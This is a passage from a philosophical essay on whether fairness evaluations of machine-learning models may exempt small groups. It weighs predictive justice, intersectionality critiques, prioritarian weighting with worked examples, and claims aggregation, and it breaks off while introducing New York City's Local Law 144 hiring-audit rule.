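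A disparity in performance is more serious when its cause is more objectionable. One example is exam invigilation software that works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Other causes are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that some researchers traced facial recognition's problems with women to photographs of celebrities in the training data. Female celebrities tend to wear more makeup than other women, so the models learned to treat makeup as a sign that a face was female. The entry leaves open whether using those photographs was a simple oversight or was connected to unjust beauty standards.

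The obvious cause of poor performance for small groups is a shortage of data. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 10,000 people will include about 100 of its members, and nobody is at fault for that. But a developer who could have collected more data on the group and chose not to can't call the resulting underperformance unavoidable. And if the group is missing from hospital records because its members couldn't get treatment, the shortage results from an injustice. According to the handout, it is also worse, other things equal, for a powerful organization to endorse an unjust model than for a weak organization to do so. A national health service would therefore have less excuse than a small contractor, and it could probably get the data more easily.

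The objection does not apply to groups in the abstract. The philosopher Brian Hedden tests fairness criteria on artificial groups, such as people assigned to one of two rooms. Lazar and Stone reply that Hedden's case involves no predictive injustice because a statistical artefact explains the difference in performance, there is no background injustice, and nothing is at stake. If we add benefits and burdens and a history of oppression, the same difference starts to look unfair. On their view, a small group has a special claim if its members are systematically disadvantaged, and its size matters mainly because it helps explain why the model performs badly.

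Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, agree that background injustice matters. In their example, two societies use the same model and have the same gap in errors, but the gap is more troubling in the society where the disadvantaged group suffers deeper injustice. Still, they think Lazar and Stone's principle misses something. They compare an algorithm that sends police patrols to places where past crime was high to one that responds to crimes recorded by evenly spaced cameras. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents to more stops and searches, yet the first seems less fair. The principle can't explain why, because both algorithms operate in the same unjust society. Loi and colleagues' explanation is that past crime data would lose much of its predictive value in a just society, while camera footage would not.

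This is a fair criticism of predictive justice as a complete theory, but it gives little support for exempting small groups. The principle states a necessary condition, so a model can satisfy it and still be unjust for other reasons.

Applying the principle to small groups raises other difficulties. The handout explicitly leaves open which groups count and how to handle intersectionality. It also describes the principle as "political, not welfarist", so Lazar and Stone are not prioritarians in the usual sense. The principle covers a wealthy member of a disadvantaged group but not a desperately poor person who belongs to no such group.

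The word "disproportionate" is especially hard to apply when one group is tiny. Suppose a change to a model would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points for 100 disadvantaged patients and lower it by 1 point for 9,900 others. The small group's gain in accuracy is 20 times the others' loss, but the change produces only 20 more correct predictions for the small group and 99 fewer for everyone else. Comparing rates is the more natural reading because the principle is about performance for groups, but a critic who relies on it should explain why the gain justifies 99 more errors among the other patients.

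Finally, predictive justice is a principle about models, while the objection is about evaluations. A model could serve a small group as well as possible even if nobody had checked, but a developer who hasn't measured its performance for that group can't know whether it needs improving. Lazar and Stone hold that predictive justice is the particular responsibility of the people who design and deploy models, so those people have a reason to find out.

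### No lower standard, or extra effort

The objection can therefore support the weak claim that evaluators must not use a lower standard for the worst off. It can also support the strong claim that developers and evaluators must make an extra effort for them, even if this leaves other people somewhat worse off.

A hospital could satisfy the weak claim without helping anybody. It could test every group with the same tolerance and the same significance level, find no problems in the small groups because the tests have almost no power, and announce that the model had passed. It could also satisfy the claim by abolishing its fairness evaluation, since no group would then face a lower standard than any other.

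The difference also affects how much data an evaluator needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two meanings of fair representation in training data. The data can match the population, or they can include enough members of each group for the model to be equally reliable for all of them. The same distinction applies to evaluation data. A representative sample of 5,000 patients will include about 50 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population. That may be enough for the weak claim, but the earlier formula requires about 118 for a 15-point gap. A random sample would need about 11,800 patients to include that many, so looking for members of the group directly would usually be cheaper.

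A critic can object to size weighting with only the weak claim, but needs the strong claim to insist that the hospital pay to find another 68 patients. The strong claim requires more support. A prioritarian can say that a benefit to these patients matters more because they are worse off, and Lazar and Stone can say that society owes them a remedy. Either way, the critic also has to say how much effort is enough, since there is nearly always another small group to study.

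## The view that choosing which groups count is a political question

On a third view, choosing which groups to evaluate is a political decision that statistics can't settle. People differ in so many ways that there is nearly always another group to study, and somebody has to decide which differences to look at. Defenders of size limits and their critics disagree about whether small groups should stay on the evaluator's list, but both assume that a list exists. Himmelreich and colleagues, for example, define their own metrics over "all relevant groups" without saying which groups are relevant.

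The main defence of this view comes from the philosopher Youjin Kong's *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022). Kong starts from intersectionality, the idea in Black feminist thought that racism, sexism and other forms of oppression combine, so that Black women can suffer harms that neither Black men nor white women do. She thinks fairness researchers have reduced this idea to dividing people by their attributes and requiring some statistic, usually the rate of favourable decisions, to be roughly equal across the resulting subgroups.

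### Kong's dilemma

Anyone who requires equal rates across subgroups has to say how finely to divide people. Kong imagines a company whose hiring model learned from 25 years of records, in which white men tended to win promotion and Asian women tended to leave. The company could require equal hiring rates for every combination of race and gender. But suppose Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees also did well, while Asian men with American citizenship and West Coast degrees did badly. The model will learn that pattern too, and the company has to decide whether the men who did badly need protection as a group or were just unlucky.

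A fairness requirement could protect every combination of attributes. With 30 yes/no attributes there are more than a billion subgroups, so even data on everyone alive would give an average of fewer than eight people in each. Kong calls this division into ever smaller groups an infinite regress, although it stops once every group is a single person. By then the requirement no longer serves its purpose, because giving every applicant the same chance of a job does not specifically address racism or sexism.

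The alternative is to evaluate only groups that are "statistically meaningful", as Kearns et al. and Hébert-Johnson et al. do in different ways. Kong argues that this repeats fairness gerrymandering, the problem Kearns et al. set out to fix. An audit by race alone can be criticized because someone chose a few groups and ignored the rest, and she thinks an audit of only large groups is arbitrary in the same way.

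The comparison is a little unfair, since Kearns and colleagues have a statistical reason for their limit. But Kong also argues that oppression can make a group too rare in the data to be included in the evaluation. In her example, Asian women were rarely promoted and many left, so the company will have few records of long-serving Asian women. If it exempts groups with few records, it won't check how the model treats these women because of how the company treated them in the past.

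Kong's real-world example is face recognition. In a well-known study of three commercial systems, error rates were 21% to 35% for Black women and at most 0.3% for white men. The standard photograph collections contained few Black women. Kong suggests that the people who gathered the pictures may have taken white and male faces as typical, and that development teams with few Black women were unlikely to notice. This kind of explanation fits less well for a group like Swiss bankers, who are rare in Polish hospital records because few of them live in Poland.

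"Statistically meaningful" can also refer to two different rules. In the paper, Kong mostly means that a group has enough data. Her summary on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, *(Un)Fairness in AI*, gives the example of an evaluator who stops dividing people by disability after finding that race and gender make a meaningful difference to the outcome but disability does not. This second rule is worse because, if few applicants are disabled, the test will have little power, and the evaluator will think the model has passed a check on disability.

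Another way to stop is to use the attributes that the law protects. Kong replies that legal protection can come late, since protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly new. The law can also fail to protect people who belong to a combination of groups. Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, recount the American case of *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women alleged that the company had hired no Black women before 1964, although it employed white women and Black men. The court rejected the claim because it combined race and sex, and refused to recognize Black women as a class in need of protection, so a larger sample would not have helped the plaintiffs.

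### A group with no category

Kong's best example is the airport body scanner. The operator pressed a button for male or female, and the machine compared the traveller's body with a standard shape for that sex. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transfeminine, describes setting off the alarm whichever button the operator chose. Kong adds that the scanners were prone to false alarms over hairstyles popular among Black women, so she expects Black nonbinary travellers to have fared worse.

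Because the system had only two genders, no audit of its false alarm rates by gender could have revealed the harm. Someone could have recruited nonbinary travellers and recorded their alarms, but only after recognizing that the category mattered. Kong argues that this recognition has to come from politics and people's experience, because a category that nobody records can't turn out to be statistically relevant.

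The later history of the scanners partly supports her. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, audited the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. According to the GAO's *Aviation Security*, the TSA had not collected data on which passengers it referred for extra screening. Yet officials at all four airports the auditors visited, and all seven outside organizations they interviewed, said the scanners or other practices could lead to more referrals for some passengers, such as transgender people.

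By June 2023 the TSA had installed new software that removed the need for the gender buttons at about 340 airports. About 52% of passengers had received a pat-down in the 2022 fiscal year, compared with about 27% at about 20 airports where the agency checked the new software. The TSA made this change without a fairness metric for nonbinary passengers. But the overall fall in pat-downs doesn't show whether nonbinary passengers benefited as much as everyone else, and to find out, the agency would have to record which passengers are nonbinary.

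### When equal rates are not enough

Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy. If the admissions model accepts a third of each group, 10 white men and 1 Black woman get in. Kong doubts that this is fair. By a 2016 estimate, about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States, and Kong argues that the profession gives Black women few mentors and many reasons not to apply. She thinks the model may need to admit two or all three of the Black women. If there are 11 places and all three get in, the acceptance rate for white men falls from 33% to 27%.

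The example is about a benefit that the model allocates, but most of the dispute over small groups is about accuracy. A patient whose diagnoses are right 90% of the time can't as easily complain that other people's are right equally often. However, a related argument applies to accuracy. Mirsch and colleagues report the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann's point that a refused loan may be an inconvenience to a privileged applicant but a disaster for someone who faces several kinds of oppression. Two groups with equal error rates can therefore suffer very different amounts of harm.

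Kong makes a more radical claim, drawn from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, that justice is mainly about ending oppression and only secondarily about who gets how much. In 2017, American mortgage lenders rejected 18.4% of Black applicants and 8.8% of white applicants. A model could equalize those rates without changing the credit scoring system or the inherited inequality behind them. Kong calls this weak fairness. Strong fairness means using models to challenge oppression. She asks, for example, how developers would redesign a model that predicts reoffending if its purpose were to help people rebuild their lives instead of keeping them in prison longer.

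### What intersectional metrics detect

Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) give some support to Kong's description of the field in their review, *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*. They searched Google Scholar for papers on intersectionality and machine learning, and chose 30 from AI conferences, journals and books. They checked each paper for six recurring themes in intersectionality scholarship, using three or four guiding questions per theme. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it addressed at least one of that theme's questions.

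Almost all the papers (97%) engaged with complexity, often by considering many subgroups, but only 53% engaged with power. Sixty percent engaged with relationality, or how social categories and structures shape one another, but this fell to 7% when the reviewers required answers to at least three questions. Of the 22 papers that cited work on intersectionality, 14 discussed power, compared with 2 of the other 8. Ovalle and colleagues also criticize Molina and Loiseau's remark about discrimination against one person in a thousand as utilitarian reasoning that neglects people at the margins.

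These figures describe what researchers write about, which is weak evidence of what their metrics miss. A statistician can devise a good test without discussing social power. Ovalle and colleagues still want researchers to use subgroup metrics, but with more attention to the groups' history and circumstances.

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested the metrics directly. They distinguish bias that simply adds up from bias specific to a combination. Suppose a lender approves loans at these rates:

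| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added-up bias | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Bias specific to the combination | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |

In the first row, being a woman costs an applicant 10 points, being Black costs 10 points, and Black women lose both. In the second row, only Black women lose anything. Kanubala and Valera measure the difference with an interaction term:

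interaction = m(Black women) − m(Black men) − m(white women) + m(white men)

This is 60 − 70 − 70 + 80 = 0 in the first row and 60 − 80 − 80 + 80 = −20 in the second. A metric that compares the best-treated group with the worst-treated one gives a 20-point gap in both rows.

Kanubala and Valera generated five artificial datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each, with two genders and two races. One had no bias, one had bias on a single attribute, one had separate biases on both (strengths of 0.85 and 0.90 in their equations), one had bias only against the combination of the two (a strength of 2.00), and one had all of these biases. They calculated four metrics on each dataset, including the size-weighted one from Kearns and colleagues.

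All four metrics were near zero when there was no bias. They were higher for two separate biases than for bias against the combination, and highest when all the kinds were present. The pattern was similar when a model was trained on three quarters of each dataset and eight metrics were applied to its predictions for the rest. Some of the eight also showed disparities in the unbiased data.

Kanubala and Valera conclude that current metrics often fail to detect discrimination specific to a combination of attributes. Their results suggest a milder conclusion. All four metrics rose steadily as the researchers strengthened this bias, so the metrics do respond to it, but they are less sensitive to it and can't distinguish it from bias that adds up from the separate attributes. The charts rescale every score to run from 0 to 1, which makes it hard to tell how much less sensitive the metrics are.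 The data are also artificial and include only two attributes.

The kind of bias behind a loan refusal may not matter to the applicant, but it should matter to anyone trying to fix the model, because a correction for women in general would give white women in the second row an advantage they don't need. Each subgroup in this experiment had about 2,500 members, so there was enough data. Small groups have less data, and measuring the interaction makes the shortage worse. If three subgroups are at 85% and the fourth is at 70%, detecting the 15-point interaction takes about 207 people in each of the four, compared with 118 per group for a simple comparison of two groups.

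### Where to stop

Mirsch and colleagues try to turn this kind of criticism into guidance, with ten desiderata for what they call a substantive approach. Several say that evaluators should treat categories as provisional, let people describe their own identities, and give affected communities the authority to contest or veto how developers use their data. Evaluators should also start by asking which combinations of disadvantage have been most silenced, rather than starting from the data at hand.

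They are also wary of collecting more data to fill every gap. Collection can expose vulnerable people to surveillance, so a community's refusal should count as a legitimate outcome, and developers may have to redesign the system to work without the data. Not using a model at all may be the right decision when nobody can find out whether it works for a small group and mistakes would be dangerous.

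But an evaluator who goes ahead still has to decide which groups to report. Kong says that any line between relevant and irrelevant subgroups can be called arbitrary, and that must include a line drawn on political grounds. A political account does handle her hiring example better than a purely statistical one. American citizens with West Coast degrees have no history of oppression as a group, so the company can reasonably leave them off its list. But real forms of oppression also combine, and a political account needs a stopping rule too, because ten yes/no attributes, each connected to a genuine injustice, give 1,024 subgroups.

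A hospital could choose which groups to evaluate by consulting its patients, publishing the list with its reasons, and letting anyone left off appeal. People could still dispute the list, but it would not be arbitrary in the way a 2% cut-off is. However, a group too small to measure may also be too small to organize, and somebody has to decide whom to consult. The procedure would still improve on current practice, since recent bias audits mostly ignore intersectional groups, according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026).

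Choosing groups politically doesn't supply the missing data either. If the patients choose a group with only 12 members, the hospital can list it but will have to report that it doesn't know how well the model works for them.

### Priority without ranking

The political view supports the prioritarian objection by giving a reason to expect a link between oppression and rarity in the data. On this view, group size is also not a neutral criterion. Mirsch and colleagues cite Kong alongside Himmelreich and colleagues, whom they credit with the claim that leaving out underrepresented groups violates prioritarian principles because these groups often face the gravest injustices. Himmelreich and colleagues assume only that the small groups include historically disadvantaged ones, which is a weaker claim.

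The two positions differ over ranking. One of the ten desiderata is to avoid weighing or ordering oppression, whereas a prioritarian has to say who is worse off than whom. Minimal justice is compatible with this desideratum, because holding models to one standard for every group requires no ranking. The stronger demand for extra effort is harder to reconcile with it, since an evaluator with the resources to study only one more group needs some way to choose that group.

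Mirsch and colleagues seem to need some ranking themselves. They want evaluators to start with the most silenced groups, and they quote the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's advice to begin with the most disadvantaged, but they insist that this doesn't make anyone's oppression more fundamental. The best way to reconcile these claims is to rank people's situations without ranking kinds of oppression, which a prioritarian could accept. For example, one can think a homeless refugee is worse off than a wealthy woman without thinking xenophobia is worse than sexism.

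Kong's view also suggests that meeting the objection would not be enough. The scanner could have met the same standard for every recorded gender, and so satisfied minimal justice for each, while still singling out nonbinary travellers. Including a group in an evaluation also does not always help its members. Undocumented migrants may be safer if a hospital never records their status, and a more accurate model for predicting reoffending may only help courts imprison people for longer. A prioritarian should agree that leaving a group out can be better in such cases, so the objection has to rest on what inclusion would do for the group's members.

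## Does giving priority to the worse off require counting small groups?

Someone who gives priority to the worse off does not have to accept minimal justice, although Himmelreich and colleagues call it a weak form of prioritarianism. Minimal justice is a rule about groups, whereas a prioritarian adds up benefits to individual people. A smaller benefit to each of 9,900 people can therefore outweigh a benefit to each of 100, even if the 100 are much worse off.

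### A sum over persons

Let w₁, w₂, … , w_N be the lifetime well-being of each of N people. A utilitarian scores an outcome by adding up these numbers. A prioritarian, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scores it by

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

where g is a strictly increasing and strictly concave function. "Strictly increasing" means that a gain to anyone improves the score. "Strictly concave" means that the curve flattens as w rises, so a gain of a given size adds less to the score if the person is already well off. The square root is a simple example. Raising someone from 16 to 25 adds 1 to the score, while raising someone from 72 to 81 adds only about 0.5.

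Derek Parfit made prioritarianism well known in a 1991 lecture. He used Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who can move to the city, where a child with a serious health condition would get treatment, or to the suburbs, which would be better for a healthy child. Parfit set the healthy child's well-being at 20 and the other child's at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburbs. A utilitarian chooses the suburbs, where the total is 34 rather than 30. A prioritarian chooses the city only if g curves steeply enough. The square root still favours the suburbs, by 8 to 7.6, while g(w) = −1/w narrowly favours the city. Prioritarianism is therefore a family of views that differ in how much priority they give the worse off.

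The formula gives the same score if two people swap levels of well-being, whatever groups they belong to. Prioritarians also care how badly off people are in absolute terms, not relative to others. Parfit compared this to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The standard fairness test instead measures how far a group is from the average.

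### 100 people against 9,900

Suppose 9,900 people are at level 81 and a small group of 100 is at level 16. The table compares three possible improvements, using the square root as g. The last column adds the two groups' average gains, so the groups count equally whatever their size.

| Improvement | Total well-being | Prioritarian score | Equal weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 gain 9 points each | +900 | +100 | +9 |
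| The 9,900 gain 0.36 points each | +3,564 | +198 | +0.36 |
| The 9,900 gain 0.18 points each | +1,782 | +99 | +0.18 |

This prioritarian would rather give 0.36 points to each of the 9,900 than 9 points to each of the 100, although the 9,900 are already five times as well off. The prioritarian considers the two groups' claims about equal when the 9,900 would gain 0.18 points each. A utilitarian considers them equal at 0.09 points, so priority roughly doubles the small group's claim. If each group gets equal weight, the claims are equal only when the 9,900 would gain 9 points each, which multiplies the small group's utilitarian claim by 99.

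Whether minimal justice is a weak form of prioritarianism therefore depends on whether the weight goes to each person or to each group. If it goes to each person, minimal justice is weaker than prioritarianism, but size weighting roughly satisfies it, because one more wrong prediction adds about the same amount to a group's weighted disparity whether the group is large or small. If it goes to each group, size weighting violates minimal justice, but minimal justice is then far more demanding than ordinary prioritarianism. Himmelreich and colleagues note that if one group is c times smaller than another, size weighting allows it a gap c times as large. In this example c is 99, so a prioritarian who doubles the small group's claim would still allow it a gap about 50 times as large.

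A critic could pick a steeper function, such as g(w) = −1/w², which makes the claims equal when the 9,900 stand to gain about 7 points each. But the size of the majority still matters. If it doubles to 19,800 people, the gain at which the claims are equal falls to about 3.3 points each, while under equal weight per group it stays at 9 however many people there are. The number of people stops mattering only if the worst-off person gets absolute priority. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a pill could either keep one person's tension headaches from getting slightly worse or cure any number of slightly better-off people of a serious chronic condition. Under absolute priority, the pill goes to the person with the headaches.

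Surveys give some idea of how much priority people support. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, the median answers of 440 respondents implied that a health gain to the poorest fifth counts six to seven times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth. Such weights depend on how health is measured. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* holds aversion to inequality fixed at a high level and finds a weight of 4.8 for the most deprived group on one continuous measure, but 21.7 on a yes/no measure of good health. All of these weights are far below 99. However, the richest fifth don't have five times as many healthy years as the poorest, so people might support more priority across a gap like the one between 16 and 81.

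### What a prioritarian would change

Prioritarians can still object to size weighting as it stands, because it includes no priority at all. They could add a factor k(G), which is larger for groups whose members are worse off:

k(G) × α(G) × |m(G) − m(overall)| ≤ ε

In the earlier hospital example, the model passed for recent refugees (a 55-point gap, weighted to 0.0055) but failed for women (a 3-point gap, weighted to 0.015). If a benefit to a refugee matters twice as much as a benefit to the average patient, the refugees' figure rises to 0.011 and the model fails for them too. If it matters seven times as much, the figure is 0.0385, and the refugees' gap is more urgent than the women's unless benefits to women also get substantial extra weight.

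This version still violates minimal justice. With a factor of seven and an ε of 0.01, a group with 1% of the patients can have a gap of 14 points, while a group with half the patients and no priority can have a gap of only 2 points. For a group with 0.1% of the patients, any gap passes. A prioritarian can accept that because so few people are affected, but Himmelreich and colleagues can't.

A prioritarian would also insist that α(G) be the group's share of the people the model will affect, not of the records. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a group that looks small in the data may be large in the population. Suppose a group has 1% of the data but 10% of the patients, and a 30-point gap. Its weighted disparity is 0.003 by share of the data, which passes, and 0.03 by share of the patients, which fails even without a priority factor. Health economists already use population shares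 when they study how benefits are distributed. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial, weights subgroups this way when it estimates how health varies with sex, deprivation and ethnicity.

Prioritarians and utilitarians also both object that size weighting checks groups one at a time. A model can therefore pass the check for every group even when the total harm is large, as in the earlier example of the lender with 250 small groups.

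Even with these changes, a pass/fail limit only roughly approximates the prioritarian formula. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) distinguishes theories whose goal can be checked against the actual distribution, such as equality, from theories that require a comparison with the feasible alternatives. Prioritarianism is the second kind. A prioritarian has no better model to prefer if nobody can narrow a 55-point gap, but wants a 3-point gap closed if a developer can close it without a downside.

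### From persons to groups

Fairness researchers usually write prioritarianism as a formula about groups, such as the earlier k × U(worst-off group) + U(better-off group). *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* introduces this formula as a weighted sum of utilities "across all people", but it adds two group averages and has no term for the groups' sizes. With k = 2, giving 9 points to each of the 100 is worth as much as giving 18 points to each of the 9,900. A version that really adds up people would be

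k × α(worst-off group) × U(worst-off group) + α(better-off group) × U(better-off group)

With k = 2, 9 points for each of the 100 people count as much as about 0.18 points for each of the 9,900, as in the worked example.

*Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that a measure without explicit weights still involves an implicit decision about weights. Leaving out the sizes here counts each member of the small group 99 times as much as each member of the large one, before k adds anything.

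That weight also depends on how the evaluator divides people into groups. Suppose the evaluator splits the 9,900 into 99 groups of 100 and adds up the averages of all 100 groups. If the 9,900 gain 0.36 points each, their groups together add 35.6. If each member of the original small group gains 9 points, that group adds 18, even with k = 2. The small group has lost its advantage, although nobody's well-being has changed. This is a serious problem in an audit with hundreds of intersectional subgroups, where the evaluator chooses how finely to divide people. A sum over persons is the same however the evaluator draws the groups.

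Group averages can also hide the people a prioritarian cares about most. The 100 people who average 16 might be 50 people at level 1 and 50 at level 31. The 9,900 might include some people at level 4, who get no priority because other members of their group are doing well. An evaluator who compares groups instead of individuals has to assume either that the members of each group are about equally well off or that the average is the best information available. The second assumption is often true, because a hospital rarely knows how well its patients' lives are going.

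Hertweck and colleagues suggest a different role for group metrics. They observe that most theories of distributive justice are about individuals. (John Rawls is an exception, because he illustrates the difference principle with the average expectations of social classes.) No real system achieves the ideal distribution, so some individuals will get less than they should. On their account, a group metric tests whether these shortfalls systematically affect members of certain groups, which would be a structural injustice.

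This argument is a better reason to evaluate small groups separately than the two-group formula. A group's size affects how much total harm a biased model does, but not whether the model's mistakes fall unfairly on the group's members. However, the argument is about bias in how mistakes are distributed, and it would also work for someone who gave the worse off no extra priority.

### Other grounds for an equal standard

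A critic who wants the same standard for a group of 100 as for a group of 9,900 therefore needs a reason other than priority, perhaps equal respect. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues write in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) that contemporary theories of distributive justice all start from the idea that people have the same fundamental worth and deserve equal concern and respect. A criminal court doesn't lower the standard of proof for defendants of a rare nationality, and one might think a hospital shouldn't lower its standard for such patients either.

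But Kuppler and colleagues add that the theories disagree about what kind of equal treatment follows. A defender of weighting groups by size can reply that counting every wrong prediction once shows equal concern. The comparison with a court works only if the hospital owes each patient a certain standard of performance, as a court owes each defendant a fair trial.

A more promising approach is to compare individuals' complaints one at a time. Each refugee can complain that the model is 55 points less accurate for people like her than on average, while each woman can complain of a 3-point gap. There are fifty times as many women, but none of them has as strong a complaint on this ground as a refugee does.

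Ignoring numbers altogether would be too extreme. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments. Many people would save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm, but would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. Voorhoeve explains both with a principle called "Aggregate Relevant Claims", on which numbers count only among claims that are close enough in strength. To determine which claims are close enough, Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes that we count a person's claim only if we could sympathize with her desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

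On this view, a gain of 0.36 points for someone at level 81 probably doesn't count against a gain of 9 points for someone at level 16. The 100 would take priority however many people were on the other side, the opposite of the square-root prioritarian's conclusion. If the 9,900 stood to gain 8 points each, their claims probably would count, and they would take priority. So the principle protects small groups from large disparities without giving every group equal weight. I think this is the most plausible basis for objecting to size weighting, which permits enormous disparities in small groups.

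The answer also depends on whether we judge complaints by the harm people suffer or by the risk they face. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, the gaps account for 55 wrong predictions among the refugees and 150 among the women. A misdiagnosed woman may suffer as much as a misdiagnosed refugee, so if we judge by harm, the complaints are equally strong and the women have more of them. The refugees' complaint is stronger only if we judge it by the risk each person faces.

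Prioritarians face the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes *ex post* prioritarianism, which applies g to the well-being people end up with, from *ex ante* prioritarianism, which applies g to each person's expected well-being. Suppose a right diagnosis leaves a patient with a well-being of 81, a wrong one leaves her with 16, and g is the square root. *Ex post*, closing the refugees' gap adds 275 to the score and closing the women's gap adds 750. *Ex ante*, they add about 248 and 582. The *ex ante* version is slightly more favorable to the refugees, but closing their gap adds more than closing the women's only if g is much steeper or the refugees are worse off for other reasons.

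The appeal to complaints also fits poorly with calling the objection prioritarian, because Voorhoeve and Michael Otsuka have used competing claims to argue against prioritarianism. In one of their cases, Anandi has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment, and has to choose a treatment before she knows which. Treatment for the severe impairment would leave her with a well-being of 4 if she develops that one and 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment for the slight impairment would leave her at 2 or 10 respectively. The second treatment is better for her on average (6 against 5.5), but an *ex post* prioritarian who values outcomes by the square root of well-being favours the first. The same prioritarian would weigh the benefits in the same way if two different people were going to develop the two impairments. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this misses a moral difference,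 since claims can compete only in the two-person case.

Prioritarians can reply that they do weigh claims, and that a person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are. But if prioritarians then add the claims up, the many weak claims of a large group can still outweigh the few strong claims of a small one.

Another possible reason to count small groups is that groups matter morally in a way that a count of their members misses. Iris Marion Young argued for comparing groups in *Equality of Whom?* (2002). In *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014), Eyal describes her view as being that the inequalities that matter most for justice come from social positions that limit some people's options, but that groups matter only insofar as they affect individuals. Lyon builds on Young's work in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*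 (2022), agreeing that individuals are the ultimate source of value. But Lyon thinks we can still evaluate how a group is faring, because relations between groups shape the lives of people who aren't yet born or whom nobody can yet identify.

There is good reason to count a hospital's future patients as well as its current ones, since a model that works badly for refugees may also harm those who arrive next year. But the majority will have future members too, so this argument doesn't show that a small group should get as much weight as a large one.

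Harm to status may depend less on how many people are affected. Young's *Status Inequality and Social Groups* starts from the legal scholar Owen Fiss's reading of the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, on which courts should ask whether a practice harms a group's status. A practice that degrades a group of 100 isn't obviously less degrading than one that degrades a group of 10,000. Still, a critic would have to show that leaving a group out of an audit lowers its status. That is easier to believe of a group with a history of official neglect than of Swiss bankers left out by the same size threshold.

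### Accuracy is not well-being

The examples so far have involved both accuracy and well-being, but prioritarianism is only about well-being. Kuppler and colleagues separate the prediction task from the decision task. An employment agency might predict which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months, and then decide who gets a place on a support programme. Prioritarianism applies to the decision. A prioritarian agency would give places first to people in the greatest hardship, and it could do so with a model that was equally accurate for everyone.

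A model can do more harm to the group for which it is more accurate. Suppose a missed disease lowers a patient's well-being by 20 points and a false alarm lowers it by 1. In one group of 100 patients, the model is 90% accurate and all 10 mistakes are false alarms, so the group loses 10 points. In another group of 100, it is 95% accurate and all 5 mistakes are missed diseases, so the group loses 100 points. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would try to help the first group, even though the second loses more.

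A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes an American algorithm that was supposed to identify patients with high medical needs but used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. As a result, fewer Black patients got the support they needed, and predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this problem.

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* replaces accuracy with the benefit or harm people get from a decision. This is closer to what prioritarians care about, but the framework counts only what people gain or lose through the decision, not how well off they are overall. Suppose a city uses a model to give rent support to poor tenants. Rich tenants gain nothing from it, so by this measure they are the worst-off group. The framework lets an evaluator avoid this result by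 comparing only people with an equal claim to support, but a prioritarian would still want to know how badly off those people are.

### What an evaluation is worth

An evaluation doesn't benefit anybody directly. It produces information, and whether that helps a small group depends on what people do with it. For a prioritarian, the expected value of evaluating a group is roughly

chance of a problem × power × chance of a fix × people affected × priority-weighted benefit to each

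Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model's true positive rate for refugees is 70% instead of 85%, and the hospital fixes half the problems it finds. The earlier simulation found a power of 9% with 5 positive cases and 95% with 120, so the chance that the evaluation leads to a fix is 0.2 × 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.9% with 5 cases and 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 9.5% with 120. If the hospital never acts on its results, the chance is zero in both cases.

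"People affected" means the future patients on whom the hospital will use the model, not the people in the evaluation data. A group with 12 members in the data might have 10,000 among future patients, in which case an evaluation could be worth a great deal. If the group is just as rare among future patients, the evaluation will usually be worth much less, even if we give generous extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

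The value can also be negative. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off. A false alarm could lead a developer to impose such a constraint unnecessarily. But the hospital doesn't always need a precise result, since it can warn doctors about the model as soon as it knows it has too little data on refugees.

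Evaluation also uses money that could help the same people in other ways. Suppose a hospital can afford either to recruit enough refugees to test its model properly or to hire interpreters for them. A prioritarian would choose whichever does more for the refugees, which could easily be hiring interpreters.

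## Are the groups left out the worst off?

The prioritarian objection also rests on the factual claim that small groups include many of the worst off. Hiring software in New York City is a good test case because the city has an explicit size threshold for leaving groups out and makes employers publish their audit results.

### New York's 2% rule

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor takes each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, and calculates its selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward. The main result is the impact ratio:

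impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

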